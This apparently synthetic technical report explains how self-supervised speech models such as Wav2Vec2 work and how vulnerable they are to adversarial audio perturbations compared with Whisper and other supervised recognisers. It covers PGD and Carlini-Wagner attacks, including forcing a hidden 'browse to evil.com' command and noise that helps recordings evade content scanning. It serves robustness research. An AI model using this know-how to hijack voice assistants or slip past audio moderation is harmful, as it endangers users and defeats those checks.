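# Adversarial attacks on Wav2Vec2 and other self-supervised speech models, compared with supervised recognisers

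## Speech recognisers, adversarial attacks and how both are measured

Automatic speech recognition converts recorded speech into text. Speech recognisers caption videos, transcribe meetings, run voice assistants and search audio for banned content. Nearly all of them are now neural networks, which are vulnerable to adversarial attacks. In an adversarial attack, someone works out how a network's output depends on its input and adds faint noise, called a perturbation, to a recording. The noise is shaped so that a person still hears the original sentence but the network outputs something else.

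A supervised speech recogniser learns from the start on audio paired with transcripts. OpenAI's widely used Whisper, for example, was trained with transcripts from the web. A self-supervised model first learns to predict hidden parts of unlabelled audio, then learns to transcribe from a smaller labelled dataset in a stage called fine-tuning. The best-known self-supervised model is Wav2Vec2, which researchers at Facebook published in 2020. Many speech systems start from one of a few public copies of it or its relatives. Whether self-supervised learning makes a recogniser more vulnerable to attack depends on what the attacker has access to and how researchers measure the damage.

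### From waveform to text

A digital recording is a long list of numbers called samples, commonly 16,000 for each second of sound. In the traditional design, described in *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), software filters the recording, cuts it into overlapping frames of about 20 milliseconds and computes a fixed set of frequency features modelled on human hearing for each frame. The network takes these features as its input. Wav2Vec2 instead learns its own features from the raw samples. In both designs, the network's encoder turns the audio into a representation, which is a sequence of vectors, one for each short slice of time.

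The recogniser then has to turn the representation into text, which is difficult because the training transcripts show which words were said but not when each letter occurs. People speak at different speeds, so a fixed rule such as "one letter per ten frames" does not work.

Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) gets round the missing timings. At every time step the network gives a probability to each character and to one extra symbol, the blank, which stands for no character at all. To obtain the text, the software merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks. With a dash for the blank, ten time steps might read

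h h e – l l – l o o

Merging the repeats gives "h e – l – l o", and deleting the blanks gives "hello". Without the blank between the two groups of l, the same procedure would give "helo". Hannun (2017) uses this example in *Sequence Modeling With CTC* to show why the blank is necessary.

Many different sequences collapse to the same text, so CTC defines the probability of a transcript y for a recording x as a sum over all of them:

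P(y | x) = Σ (over alignments that collapse to y) Π (over time steps t) p_t(a_t | x)

Here a_t is the alignment's symbol at step t. The training loss is the negative logarithm of this sum. For 100 time steps and a 50-character transcript, the sum has almost 10^40 terms, but a dynamic programming method makes the calculation fast by merging alignments that have reached the same point. The formula also assumes that, given the audio, the probabilities at one step do not depend on the symbols chosen at the others, which is CTC's main limitation. If someone says "triple A", both "triple A" and "AAA" are good transcripts, but a CTC network that has begun with "A" cannot use that choice to make a second "A" more likely.

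An attention decoder drops this assumption. Chan, Jaitly and colleagues (2015), in *Listen, Attend and Spell*, built an early one for speech, which emits text one character at a time. Before each character the decoder compares its internal state with every encoder vector, turns the match scores into weights that add up to one, and blends the vectors accordingly into a summary of the relevant stretch of sound. From that summary and the characters already emitted it computes probabilities for the next:

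P(y | x) = Π P(y_i | x, y_1, …, y_{i−1})

Whisper works on the same principle, with tokens (words or pieces of words) in place of single characters.

The two designs fail differently. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a corrupted representation can make Whisper's decoder repeat phrases in a loop or produce fluent text unrelated to the recording. In one example, a Portuguese sentence about a train arriving ten minutes late came out as a subtitling credit and a thank-you to viewers. A CTC network, unlike Whisper's decoder, does not base its predictions on its own earlier output, and it cannot emit more symbols than there are time steps, so its errors stay local and tend to look like misspellings.

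Self-supervised encoders are usually paired with CTC but can also be used without it. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), which describes Meta's recogniser for more than 1,600 languages, fits Wav2Vec2-type encoders with either a CTC layer or a Transformer decoder. In *Open ASR Leaderboard*, a public ranking of recognisers, Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025) counted the designs of the open models as of 27 March 2026. Of the 15 entries with self-supervised encoders, 14 used CTC, compared with 3 of the 25 built on Whisper's encoder. Directly comparing Wav2Vec2 with Whisper therefore also compares CTC with an attention decoder, so a difference in robustness could come from either the training or the decoding method.

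### How the attacks work

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the small change to a picture that most increased an image classifier's error. They found changes that people could hardly see but that made the classifier misclassify the picture. The same change could also make a second classifier, trained on a different subset of the data, misclassify it.

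Five years later, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, a CTC speech recogniser, in *Audio Adversarial Examples*. They took 100 test recordings, chose ten false transcripts for each, and made the recogniser output the chosen text exactly every time.

This was a targeted attack, one that aims at a particular false transcript. An untargeted attack aims at any wrong transcript. Write x for the recording, δ for the perturbation, f for the recogniser and y for the true transcript, and let the loss L measure how far the recogniser's output is from a given text. The untargeted attacker looks for the δ that will

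maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The bound ε caps the noise, either its total energy or its largest single sample. The targeted attacker picks a false transcript t and looks for the δ that will

minimise L(f(x + δ), t) + c‖δ‖²

where the constant c sets the price of noise energy against the price of missing the target.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual method for the untargeted problem. Training a network means computing how the loss changes with each weight and adjusting the weights to lower it. PGD instead keeps the weights fixed, computes how the loss changes with each sample of the recording, and shifts every sample slightly in the direction that raises the loss. If the total perturbation exceeds the bound, PGD replaces it with the nearest permitted one. It then repeats these steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant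 to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD on image networks from many random starting points and kept reaching nearly the same loss. They took this to suggest that an attacker who relies on gradients will seldom do much better than PGD.

The targeted Carlini-Wagner attack starts with a generous limit on the noise and adjusts the perturbation until the recogniser outputs the chosen sentence. It then repeatedly tightens the limit, continuing from the current perturbation, until it can no longer produce that sentence. The experimenter measures the noise level of the quietest successful perturbation the search found. With PGD, the experimenter instead sets the noise level in advance and measures how much damage the attack does.

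Both are searches, and a search can fail for reasons that have little to do with the model's robustness. In *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, Olivier and Raj (2022) suspected that attacks on some deep encoder-decoder recognisers may fail because the gradients are hard to follow. Although a successful attack proves that a harmful perturbation exists, a failed one is much weaker evidence that none does.

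Researchers have disagreed about whether untargeted attacks on speech matter. Carlini and Wagner thought them mostly uninteresting, since turning "sentence" into "sentense" does little for an attacker. That is fair for a voice assistant, where the attacker wants a specific command to go through. It is less convincing for a system that scans audio for banned content or keeps records for compliance because, as Nafez and colleagues argue, a gibberish transcript is enough to get a recording past the check. They add that, in principle, a recogniser that kept the right transcript against every permitted perturbation would also be safe from targeted attacks. A recogniser that resists targeted attacks, however, can still be made to output gibberish.

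Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the victim model. In a white-box attack, the attacker computes the perturbation using the victim's own weights and gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes it on a different model, the proxy, and plays the result unchanged to the victim. The proxy might be a public model that a company has fine-tuned to make a private one. In the version Nafez and colleagues study, the attacker never queries the victim while making the perturbation, so keeping the weights secret and limiting access offer no protection if the perturbation also works on the victim.

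Most of these experiments alter the digital file directly. Carlini and Wagner's perturbations stopped working when played through a loudspeaker and recorded with a microphone. Although others later developed attacks that work when played aloud and re-recorded, results on digital files apply more directly to uploaded recordings than to someone speaking to a device across a room.

### Counting errors and noise

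Word error rate (WER) compares the recogniser's output with a reference transcript. It counts the substitutions S, deletions D and insertions I needed to turn one into the other, and divides by the number of words N in the reference:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose the reference is "the train leaves at nine" and the output is "so the rain leaves nine". The output has one insertion ("so"), one substitution ("rain" for "train") and one deletion ("at"). Three errors in a five-word reference give a WER of 60%.

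Character error rate (CER) applies the same formula to characters, and it can differ sharply from WER. Nafez and colleagues give a Polish example in which a CTC model splits the word "zbiory" into "z biory". This counts as a substitution and an insertion against a single reference word, a WER of 200%, but as only one extra space against six letters, a CER of about 17%. WER can exceed 100% because the number of insertions has no limit, and an attention decoder stuck in a loop can produce many of them.

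*Generative vs. Encoder Large Language Models for ASR Evaluation* (2026) criticises WER for strict matching that penalises differences in casing or small changes of wording. Srivastav and colleagues reduce the problem by removing punctuation and capitals and standardising numbers and spelling before counting errors. WER remains insensitive to meaning after such normalisation, so omitting "not" counts as one error, just as omitting "the" does.

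The meaning of a WER also depends on the type of attack. Experimenters measure an untargeted attack against the true transcript, so a high WER means success. They often measure a targeted attack against the attacker's chosen sentence, in which case a low WER means success. A targeted attack with a WER of 50% on this measure has put roughly half of the attacker's text into the output, but the output may still be useless as a command.

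For the loudness of the perturbation, the common measure is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels:

SNR = 20 · log₁₀(‖x‖ / ‖δ‖)

where ‖x‖ and ‖δ‖ are the overall amplitudes of the speech and the noise. Higher values mean quieter noise. At 30 dB the ratio of amplitudes is 10^1.5, or about 32, so the noise has roughly 3% of the speech's amplitude. Power goes with the square of amplitude, which makes the noise a thousandth as powerful as the speech.

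| SNR | Noise power relative to speech | Noise amplitude relative to speech |
|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | 1/100 | 10% |
| 27 dB | about 1/500 | 4.5% |
| 30 dB | 1/1,000 | 3.2% |
| 40 dB | 1/10,000 | 1% |

Olivier and Raj treat noise as no hindrance to a human listener at an SNR of 20 dB or higher, and as imperceptible at 30 to 40 dB. These thresholds are approximate because SNR averages over the whole recording, while listeners notice noise mostly in the gaps in speech. At 27 dB, Nafez and colleagues obtained 0.97 out of 1 on a computed measure of intelligibility and 3.0 on a quality scale that runs to about 4.5. They describe a faint hiss that a listener might notice between words.

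Decibel figures from different papers may not be directly comparable. Carlini and Wagner compared the loudest sample of the perturbation with the loudest sample of the recording and reported the result as a negative number, so their average of −31 dB is not equivalent to an SNR of 31 dB.

### Three meanings of "robust"

*White-box robustness* is how much noise an attacker who has the model's weights must add for the attack to succeed. It is a property of a single model, and researchers measure it as the WER at a given SNR or as the SNR at which a targeted attack succeeds.

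*Resistance to transfer* is a model's ability to withstand perturbations made on another model. It depends on the pair of models, specifically on how far they share the same weak directions. If a perturbation made on another model fools a model at 30 dB, an ideal white-box attacker could do at least as much harm at 30 dB by using the same perturbation. But a model that is easily fooled by a white-box attack may be unaffected by perturbations made on other models. Two groups of models can therefore be equally fragile in white-box tests but differ greatly in their resistance to transfer.

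*Robustness to ordinary noise* is how well a recogniser copes with traffic, echo, other voices and cheap microphones. Such noise is not designed to cause errors, so it generally has to be much louder than adversarial noise to cause them. For classifiers whose decision boundary is nearly flat, *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) derives that random noise must be about √d times larger than the worst-case perturbation to change the output, where d is the number of input values. One second of audio has 16,000 values, which makes the factor about 126, or 42 dB. The theorem does not cover recognisers that output whole sentences, so this figure is only a guide, but measurements on Whisper come close to it. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, report that white noise as powerful as the speech itself (0 dB) raised the WER of the multilingual "base" model from 3.4%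 to 77.9%. Adversarial noise with a ten-thousandth of that power (40 dB) raised it to 80.4%.

*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) scores recognisers separately on everyday distortions and on white-box attacks, and the two rankings differ. A recogniser's good performance in noisy rooms is therefore poor evidence of how well it withstands attacks.

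## How Wav2Vec2 and its relatives are built and pretrained

Self-supervised pretraining lets a speech model learn from recordings without transcripts. Recordings are plentiful, but transcribing them takes human labour, and most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have little transcribed speech. In *wav2vec 2.0*, Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020) pretrained a network on recordings alone, then fine-tuned it on as little as ten minutes of transcribed speech. Wav2Vec2 has three parts: convolutional layers that condense the waveform, a Transformer that relates each moment to the rest of the recording, and a quantiser that supplies the correct answers for the parts hidden from the Transformer during pretraining.

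### From the waveform to context vectors

The input is the raw waveform, at 16,000 samples per second, rescaled to a mean of zero and a variance of one. It passes through seven convolutional layers. Each layer slides a short window along its input and computes 512 weighted sums at every position. The windows are 10, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2 values wide, and they move forward by 5, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 2 values at a time. These steps multiply to 320 samples, so the last layer produces one vector of 512 numbers every 20 milliseconds. Each vector depends on 400 samples, or 25 milliseconds of sound, and one second of audio yields 49 vectors. Traditional frequency features use frames of similar length, but these layers learn their weights in training.

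During pretraining, the software then masks about half of the vectors. It picks 6.5% of the time steps at random and masks ten steps from each one onwards, letting the masked spans overlap. A step stays visible only if none of the ten starting points that would cover it is picked, which has a probability of 0.935^10, or about 51%. The software replaces each of the other 49% with the same learned vector. An average masked span lasts about 0.3 seconds, long enough to cover a short syllable. When Baevski and colleagues masked single steps instead, the task became trivial and the resulting speech recognition was poor, presumably because the model could work out each masked step from the neighbouring sounds.

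The partly masked sequence goes into the Transformer, a stack of identical blocks. Each block applies self-attention, which matches, weights and blends vectors as an attention decoder does, but compares the audio vectors with one another. An extra convolution spanning 128 steps supplies information about their order. The Transformer's output at a masked step, called the context vector, therefore draws on the unmasked audio on either side.

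The paper describes two model sizes, which use the same convolutional layers. Base has 12 Transformer blocks, vectors of 768 numbers and 95 million parameters. Large has 24 blocks, vectors of 1,024 numbers and 317 million parameters.

### The quantiser

Training the network requires a correct answer for each masked step. The quantiser produces it by taking the convolutional output vector for that step, before masking, and replacing it with one of a finite set of codes. The quantiser has two codebooks of 320 learned vectors each. It picks one vector from each codebook, joins the two and applies a linear transformation, so there are 320 × 320 = 102,400 possible codes.

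To choose an entry, the quantiser computes a score l_{g,v} for every entry v in codebook g and converts the scores into probabilities:

p_{g,v} = exp((l_{g,v} + n_v)/τ) / Σ_k exp((l_{g,k} + n_k)/τ)

Here n is random noise, which makes the quantiser try different entries, and the sum runs over all 320 entries k of the codebook. The temperature τ sets how strongly the probability concentrates on the highest score. It starts at 2 and falls during training to 0.5 in the Base model and 0.1 in Large. The quantiser uses the entry with the highest probability. Picking a maximum gives no useful gradient, so training uses the gradients of the smooth probabilities instead, and the codebooks can then learn together with the rest of the network.

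Baevski and colleagues found that quantised codes were better pretraining targets than the original continuous vectors. They pretrained Base models with different targets, fine-tuned each on ten hours of transcribed speech and averaged the WER over three runs. The WER was 7.97% with codes as targets and 8.58% with continuous vectors. The continuous targets made the pretraining task easier, and the network identified the right one 78% of the time, compared with 62% for codes. They explain that a continuous vector preserves details of the speaker and the background, which help the network match it to its surroundings but are of little use for recognising words. Quantising the Transformer's input as well as the targets raised the WER to 12.18%, because it discarded information the Transformer needed.

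### The contrastive loss

At each masked step the network has to pick the true code out of a line-up with 100 wrong ones, called distractors. The loss for step t is

L_m = −log [ exp(sim(c_t, q_t)/κ) / Σ (over q̃ in Q_t) exp(sim(c_t, q̃)/κ) ]

with these symbols:

- c_t is the Transformer's context vector at the masked step;
- q_t is the true code for that step;
- Q_t is the line-up of 101 candidates, the true code and the 100 distractors, and q̃ stands for each candidate in turn;
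- sim(a, b) is cosine similarity, the product aᵀb divided by the lengths of the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 at right angles and −1 when they are opposite;
- κ is a temperature, fixed at 0.1.

The fraction in the brackets is the probability the network gives to the true code. Suppose the true code has a similarity of 0.6 to the context vector and each of the 100 distractors has a similarity of 0.2. Dividing by 0.1 gives 6 and 2, so the true code contributes e^6 ≈ 403 and the distractors contribute 100 × e^2 ≈ 739. The probability is then 403/1,142, or about 35%, and the loss is −log 0.35 ≈ 1.04. If training raises the true code's similarity to 0.8, the probability rises to 80% and the loss falls to 0.22. A network that scored all 101 candidates equally would give each a probability of 1/101, for a loss of 4.62.

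The low temperature is necessary because cosine similarity cannot exceed 1. With κ = 1, the similarities in the example would give the true code a probability of only 1.5%. Even a perfect match against 100 exactly opposite distractors would have a probability of 7%.

The software samples the 100 distractors uniformly from the other masked steps of the same utterance. A Base training clip lasts 15.6 seconds and has about 780 time steps, of which some 380 are masked. The speaker, microphone and room are usually the same throughout a clip, so they do little to distinguish the true code from the distractors. The steps differ mostly in their speech sounds. The loss pulls each context vector towards one code and away from others, which also shapes the geometry of the representation and may affect robustness.

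A second term keeps the whole codebook in use:

L = L_m + αL_d, where L_d = (1/GV) Σ_g Σ_v p̄_{g,v} log p̄_{g,v}

G is the number of codebooks (2), V is the number of entries in each (320), α is a weight of 0.1, and p̄_{g,v} is the average probability of entry v over a batch of recordings. For one codebook, the inner sum is 0 if the quantiser always chooses the same entry and −5.77 if it uses all 320 equally often, so minimising the loss favours using the entries equally.

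Pretraining uses no text. Baevski and colleagues used either the 960 hours of audio in LibriSpeech, a standard collection of English audiobook readings, or 53,200 hours from LibriVox, the volunteer audiobook project from which LibriSpeech is drawn. Pretraining the Large model on the larger set took 5.2 days on 128 graphics processors. Few users can afford to repeat this, and most have no reason to, since the trained weights are public.

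### Fine-tuning on transcripts

The quantiser is used only in pretraining. To make a speech recogniser, Baevski and colleagues added a linear layer on top of the Transformer, which converts each context vector into scores for the letters and a few other symbols. They then trained the network on transcribed speech with the CTC loss, updating only the new layer for the first 10,000 steps and then the Transformer as well. The convolutional layers stayed frozen throughout. Two recognisers fine-tuned this way from the same public model therefore have identical convolutional layers, even if they were trained on different transcripts.

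During fine-tuning, the software still masks some time steps and some of the 512 channels, now to guard against overfitting. The finished recogniser masks nothing when it transcribes a recording.

The paper's best-known result is a WER of 4.8% on LibriSpeech's "clean" test set after fine-tuning on ten minutes of speech, which amounts to 48 recordings. This result depends heavily on a separate language model, a network trained on text that steers the output towards likely word sequences. Without it, the same recogniser had a WER of 40.2%. With more transcripts the language model matters much less, as these results for the Large model show:

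| Pretraining audio | Transcribed audio | WER without language model (clean / other) | WER with language model (clean / other) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53,200 hours | 10 minutes | 40.2% / 38.7% | 4.8% / 8.2% |
| 53,200 hours | 960 hours | 2.2% / 4.5% | 1.8% / 3.3% |
| None | 960 hours | 3.0% / 7.7% | 2.1% / 4.6% |

"Other" is LibriSpeech's harder test set. For the last row, Baevski and colleagues trained the same network from scratch on transcribed speech alone. By this report's definitions, it is a supervised model with Wav2Vec2's architecture. Such networks are useful for studying attacks because they differ from the self-supervised version only in their training.

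### What HuBERT, data2vec and WavLM change

The three best-known relatives keep the masking and most of the network but replace the target that the network predicts.

HuBERT separates the making of targets from the training of the network. Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021), in *HuBERT*, first computed standard frequency features for every short frame of LibriSpeech and sorted the frames into 100 groups with k-means, a simple clustering algorithm. The number of a frame's group became its label. They then masked parts of the audio and trained the network to predict the labels of the masked frames. The probability of label c at step t is

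p(c) = exp(sim(A·o_t, e_c)/τ) / Σ (over all labels c′) exp(sim(A·o_t, e_c′)/τ)

where o_t is the Transformer's output, A a learned matrix, e_c a learned vector for label c, and τ again 0.1. The formula closely resembles the contrastive loss. The main difference is in the alternatives: Wav2Vec2 compares the true code with 100 moments sampled from the same recording, whereas HuBERT compares the true label with a fixed list of labels that is the same for every recording.

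The first labels are crude, so Hsu and colleagues repeated the process. They sorted the output of the trained network's sixth Transformer block into 500 groups and trained a second network with those groups as labels. For the larger models, they made labels from the second network's ninth block. They argue that consistent labels matter more than correct ones, since a network can learn the sequential structure of speech even when the groups do not match the actual sounds.

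In data2vec there are neither codes nor labels. Baevski, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *data2vec*, used two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. The teacher receives the complete recording and the student the masked one. At each masked step the student has to reproduce the average output of the teacher's top eight Transformer blocks, and the loss is the squared difference between the two vectors. Gradient descent trains only the student. After each update the software moves the teacher's weights Δ slightly towards the student's weights θ:

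Δ ← τΔ + (1 − τ)θ

The value of τ rises from 0.999 to 0.9999 over the first 30,000 updates, so the teacher is a running average of roughly the last thousand student versions at first and the last ten thousand later. The two copies could match trivially by outputting the same constant vector everywhere. Normalising the teacher's outputs before averaging them helps to prevent this.

The teacher's targets are continuous and come from the top of a Transformer, so each one reflects the whole recording. The continuous targets that had worked less well in Wav2Vec2 came from the convolutional layers, where each vector covers only 25 milliseconds.

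*WavLM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) builds on HuBERT. It keeps the cluster labels but mixes other sounds into a fifth of the training recordings, covering less than half of each one. The network must still predict the labels of the original, clean speech. For the Base model, the added sound was always a second utterance from the same batch. In the larger training runs, a tenth of the mixtures, or about 2% of all recordings, used background noise instead. WavLM's "denoising" therefore mostly trains the network to follow one speaker while another talks, and it involves no adversarial noise. With the pretrained network frozen, removing the mixing raised the error rate at working out who spoke when from 4.55% to 6.03%, but slightly lowered the WER on ordinary speech recognition, from 6.21% to 6.08%.

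Chen and colleagues also changed how the Transformer handles the distance between time steps, making it depend on the sound at each step. They trained the larger models on more varied audio: 60,000 hours of audiobooks, 10,000 hours from sources including podcasts and YouTube, and 24,000 hours from the European Parliament.

### One network, four training goals

Despite these different goals, the networks are almost the same. All four use seven convolutional layers with identical widths and step sizes, followed by 12 Transformer blocks in the Base version and 24 in the Large one. Chen and colleagues list the parameter counts of three of them:

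| Size | Wav2Vec2 | HuBERT | WavLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 95.04 million | 94.68 million | 94.70 million |
| Large | 317.38 million | 316.61 million | 316.62 million |

*Watch What You Pretrain For* (Olivier, Abdullah and Raj, 2022) describes the models in this family as differing only in very minor ways in architecture but substantially in training. Recognisers built from these models usually use the CTC loss and output single characters.

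Their training data overlap too. LibriSpeech and the 60,000-hour collection both come from LibriVox, so most public English models in the family were trained largely on recordings of the same volunteers reading the same kind of books. Even in WavLM's broader mixture, audiobooks make up almost two-thirds of the hours. If a perturbation made on HuBERT also fools Wav2Vec2, the cause could therefore be self-supervised learning, the shared architecture, the shared audio or the shared output method. An experiment has to vary these separately to tell which one matters.

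### The supervised models used for comparison

Supervised recognisers differ from the family, and from one another, in much more than their training goal.

DeepSpeech2 is the oldest of the supervised recognisers that attack studies commonly use. Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues built it at the Chinese company Baidu and described it in *Deep Speech 2* (2015). Its input is a spectrogram, which gives the strength of each frequency in each short slice of time. The spectrogram passes through one to three convolutional layers and then up to seven recurrent layers, which process the sequence step by step and carry a summary forwards or backwards in time. Like Wav2Vec2, it outputs characters through CTC.

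SpeechBrain (Ravanelli, Parcollet and colleagues, 2021) is an open-source toolkit released with trained models. Its best LibriSpeech recogniser, publicly available as *asr-transformer-transformerlm-librispeech*, combines convolutional layers with a Transformer and has a WER of 2.46% on the clean test set. It is a useful comparison because it was trained on the same audiobooks as the self-supervised family, but with transcripts from the start. Training combined a CTC loss on the encoder with an attention decoder with a vocabulary of about 5,000 word pieces. The toolkit can compute frequency features inside the network and pass gradients through them to the waveform, so an attacker with the weights can optimise a perturbation sample by sample, as with a raw-waveform model.

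OpenAI designed Whisper partly in response to self-supervised learning. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) argued that pretraining on audio alone gives a good encoder but no decoder of similar quality. Users must then fine-tune the model, often on one narrow dataset, where it may learn patterns that don't hold in other data. Radford and colleagues instead collected 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the web, including 117,000 hours in 96 languages other than English. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) explains that this supervision is "weak" because nobody guarantees that the transcripts are accurate. Radford and colleagues filtered out many that looked machine-made, such as those entirely in capitals or without commas. Whisper computes 80 frequency features every 10 milliseconds, and a convolutional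 layer then halves the rate, so its encoder works in steps of 20 milliseconds like Wav2Vec2's. The original models range from 39 million to 1.55 billion parameters.

Canary and Parakeet are two series of speech recognisers from Nvidia. *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* (Sekoyan, Koluguri and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 versions, which cover 25 European languages. Both use the FastConformer, an encoder that adds convolutions to each Transformer block and shortens the input early, to one vector per 80 milliseconds. Canary has an attention decoder and can also translate. Parakeet has a transducer, a decoder that resembles CTC but also uses the symbols already emitted.

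Canary and Parakeet are linked to Whisper through their training data. Humans labelled about 13% of Canary's training data, and software transcribed most of the rest. Sekoyan and colleagues worried that their models might learn to invent text from transcripts produced with Whisper, so they added 36,000 hours of non-speech audio paired with empty transcripts. If a perturbation transferred from Whisper to Canary, this link could be part of the reason.

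| Model | Input | Network | Training data | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2 | Raw waveform | 7 convolutional layers, then 12 or 24 Transformer blocks | 960 or 53,200 hours of unlabelled audiobooks, then 10 minutes to 960 hours with transcripts | Characters, by CTC |
| HuBERT | Raw waveform | As Wav2Vec2, with an additional 48-block size | 960 or 60,000 hours of unlabelled audiobooks, then 10 minutes to 960 hours with transcripts | Characters, by CTC |
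| data2vec | Raw waveform | As Wav2Vec2 | 960 hours of unlabelled audiobooks (Base), then up to 960 hours with transcripts | Characters, by CTC |
| WavLM | Raw waveform | As Wav2Vec2, with a different treatment of position | 960 hours of unlabelled audiobooks or 94,000 hours of mixed English, then up to 960 hours with transcripts | Characters, by CTC |
| DeepSpeech2 | Spectrogram | 1 to 3 convolutional and 1 to 7 recurrent layers | 11,940 hours of transcribed English | Characters, by CTC |
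| SpeechBrain Transformer | Frequency features | Convolutional layers and Transformer | 960 hours of transcribed audiobooks | Word pieces, by attention decoder with CTC |
| Whisper | Spectrogram | Transformer encoder and decoder | 680,000 hours of web audio with transcripts | Word pieces, by attention decoder |
| Canary-1B-v2 | Spectrogram | FastConformer encoder, Transformer decoder | 1.7 million hours for transcription and translation | Word pieces, by attention decoder |
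| Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3 | Spectrogram | FastConformer encoder, transducer | About 660,000 hours with transcripts | Word pieces, by transducer |

Wav2Vec2 and Whisper differ in every column of this table. DeepSpeech2 matches the Wav2Vec2 family in its output method, and SpeechBrain's Transformer matches it in its audio. Only a Wav2Vec2 network trained from scratch matches the family in everything except pretraining.

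### Use of the family in 2025 and 2026

Researchers began reusing public encoders soon after Wav2Vec2 appeared. Ravanelli and colleagues reported in 2021 that their best recognisers for Common Voice, a collection of volunteer recordings, all started from a Wav2Vec2 encoder pretrained on 100,000 hours of multilingual speech. On English, the recogniser built on this encoder had a WER of 15.6%, compared with 24.9% for a smaller supervised network.

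Later work made the encoders larger and extended them to more languages. *Omnilingual ASR* describes how Meta, Facebook's parent company, moved from XLS-R, a multilingual encoder with about 2 billion parameters, to MMS, which covers more than 1,100 languages. In November 2025, Meta added public encoders with 300 million, 1 billion, 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, trained on 4.3 million hours of speech, about 80 times as much as the largest set in the original Wav2Vec2 paper. The smallest has the same depth, width and parameter count as the Large Wav2Vec2 of 2020, and all four use the same contrastive task with 100 distractors. Meta's researchers still call the method "one of the most prominent and effective" for learning from unlabelled speech. They did change the fine-tuning for the CTC versions by training the entire network together, so the convolutional layers may differ between fine-tuned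 copies.

The best indication for 2026 is the March count of open recognisers mentioned earlier, in which self-supervised models were a substantial minority. They are especially useful for languages with few transcripts. Neither source shows how many commercial products run on them. Companies seldom disclose which public model they started from, so an attacker would have to guess which one is a good proxy.

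## Comparisons when the attacker has the model's weights

An attacker who has the model's weights does not need a proxy model. The weights of Wav2Vec2, Whisper and most of their competitors are public, so researchers can run the same attack on several recognisers and compare the effects. In these white-box tests, self-supervised models as a group are no more fragile than supervised ones. They often lose less accuracy to noise made for a single recording, but the size of this advantage varies widely between studies. In the one benchmark that also tested a single noise shared by all recordings, most self-supervised models did worse than Whisper.

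### Forcing a chosen sentence

In March 2022, Olivier and Raj ran the targeted Carlini-Wagner attack on seven recognisers. They used 100 recordings from LibriSpeech's clean test set and up to 5,000 optimisation steps per recording. For each recording, they chose whichever of three false sentences was closest in length to the true transcript as the target. Three of the recognisers were versions of Wav2Vec2. The other four were supervised: two Transformers and two LSTMs (an older, recurrent type of network). One of each type used an attention decoder and the other used CTC. All seven were trained on the same 960 hours of audiobooks, though one Wav2Vec2 model was trained with transcripts for only 100 of those hours.

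| Model | Targeted attack: success rate | Targeted attack: average SNR | Genetic attack: WER (clean WER) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, attention decoder | 66% | 14 dB | 25.5% (5.0%) |
| LSTM, CTC | 91% | 23 dB | 24.3% (6.2%) |
| Transformer, attention decoder | 100% | 37 dB | 21.6% (4.1%) |
| Transformer, CTC | 100% | 40 dB | 20.6% (5.9%) |
| Wav2Vec2 Base, 100 hours of transcripts | 100% | 35 dB | 13.2% (6.3%) |
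| Wav2Vec2 Base, 960 hours | 100% | 35 dB | 16.6% (3.5%) |
| Wav2Vec2 Large, 960 hours | 100% | 32 dB | 11.1% (2.9%) |

The attack never failed on a Transformer, with or without self-supervised pretraining, but Wav2Vec2 needed slightly louder noise. The best-matched pair is the supervised Transformer with CTC and the Wav2Vec2 Base fine-tuned on 960 hours, which were trained on the same audio with the same loss. The attacker needed 5 dB more noise against Wav2Vec2, or about three times the power. This would hardly matter in practice, because even noise at 32 dB is in the range that Olivier and Raj consider imperceptible.

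The LSTMs look far more robust to targeted attacks. Attacks on the LSTM with an attention decoder used noise that averaged 14 dB below the speech, or 4% of its power, which anyone would hear, and a third of them still failed. But under untargeted PGD, the LSTMs lost more accuracy than the Transformers at the same noise level. LSTMs may be easy to confuse but hard to steer towards a particular sentence, or the targeted search may have got stuck. Olivier and Raj could not tell which, and concluded that comparisons between models should use several attacks.

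Olivier and Raj's October 2022 study of Whisper shows more clearly that an attack can suit some designs better than others. The standard Carlini-Wagner attack worked poorly on Whisper, and they traced the problem to the first token of the output, which was particularly hard to push towards the target. The attack began to work when they doubled that token's weight in the loss. If they had tested only the standard attack, Whisper would have seemed much more robust than it is.

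With this change, Olivier and Raj tried to make nine Whisper models transcribe "OK Google, browse to evil.com" in place of 17 LibriSpeech recordings. The attack succeeded on 13 to 17 of the recordings for the four English-only models, at average signal-to-noise ratios of 39 to 41 dB. It succeeded on 9 to 14 for the five multilingual models, and the larger ones needed louder noise. The average ratio fell from 36.6 dB for the smallest to 26.6 dB for the largest, a tenfold difference in noise power. Olivier and Raj suggest that multilingual training may help against targeted attacks, but the evidence is thin, since one recording out of 17 changes the success rate by six percentage points. They also say they counted only attacks above 30 dB as successes, but the averages for the two largest multilingual models are below that, so the limit for those models must have been looser.

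SpeechBrain's LibriSpeech Transformer, attacked for comparison, failed on all 17 recordings at 37 dB. The English-only Whisper models therefore failed under noise at least as quiet as that, and quieter than the noise that Wav2Vec2 failed under in March. The largest multilingual Whisper model failed only under louder noise than any Wav2Vec2 model did. Comparisons across the two studies are rough, because the second used fewer steps, a different target and the modified loss.

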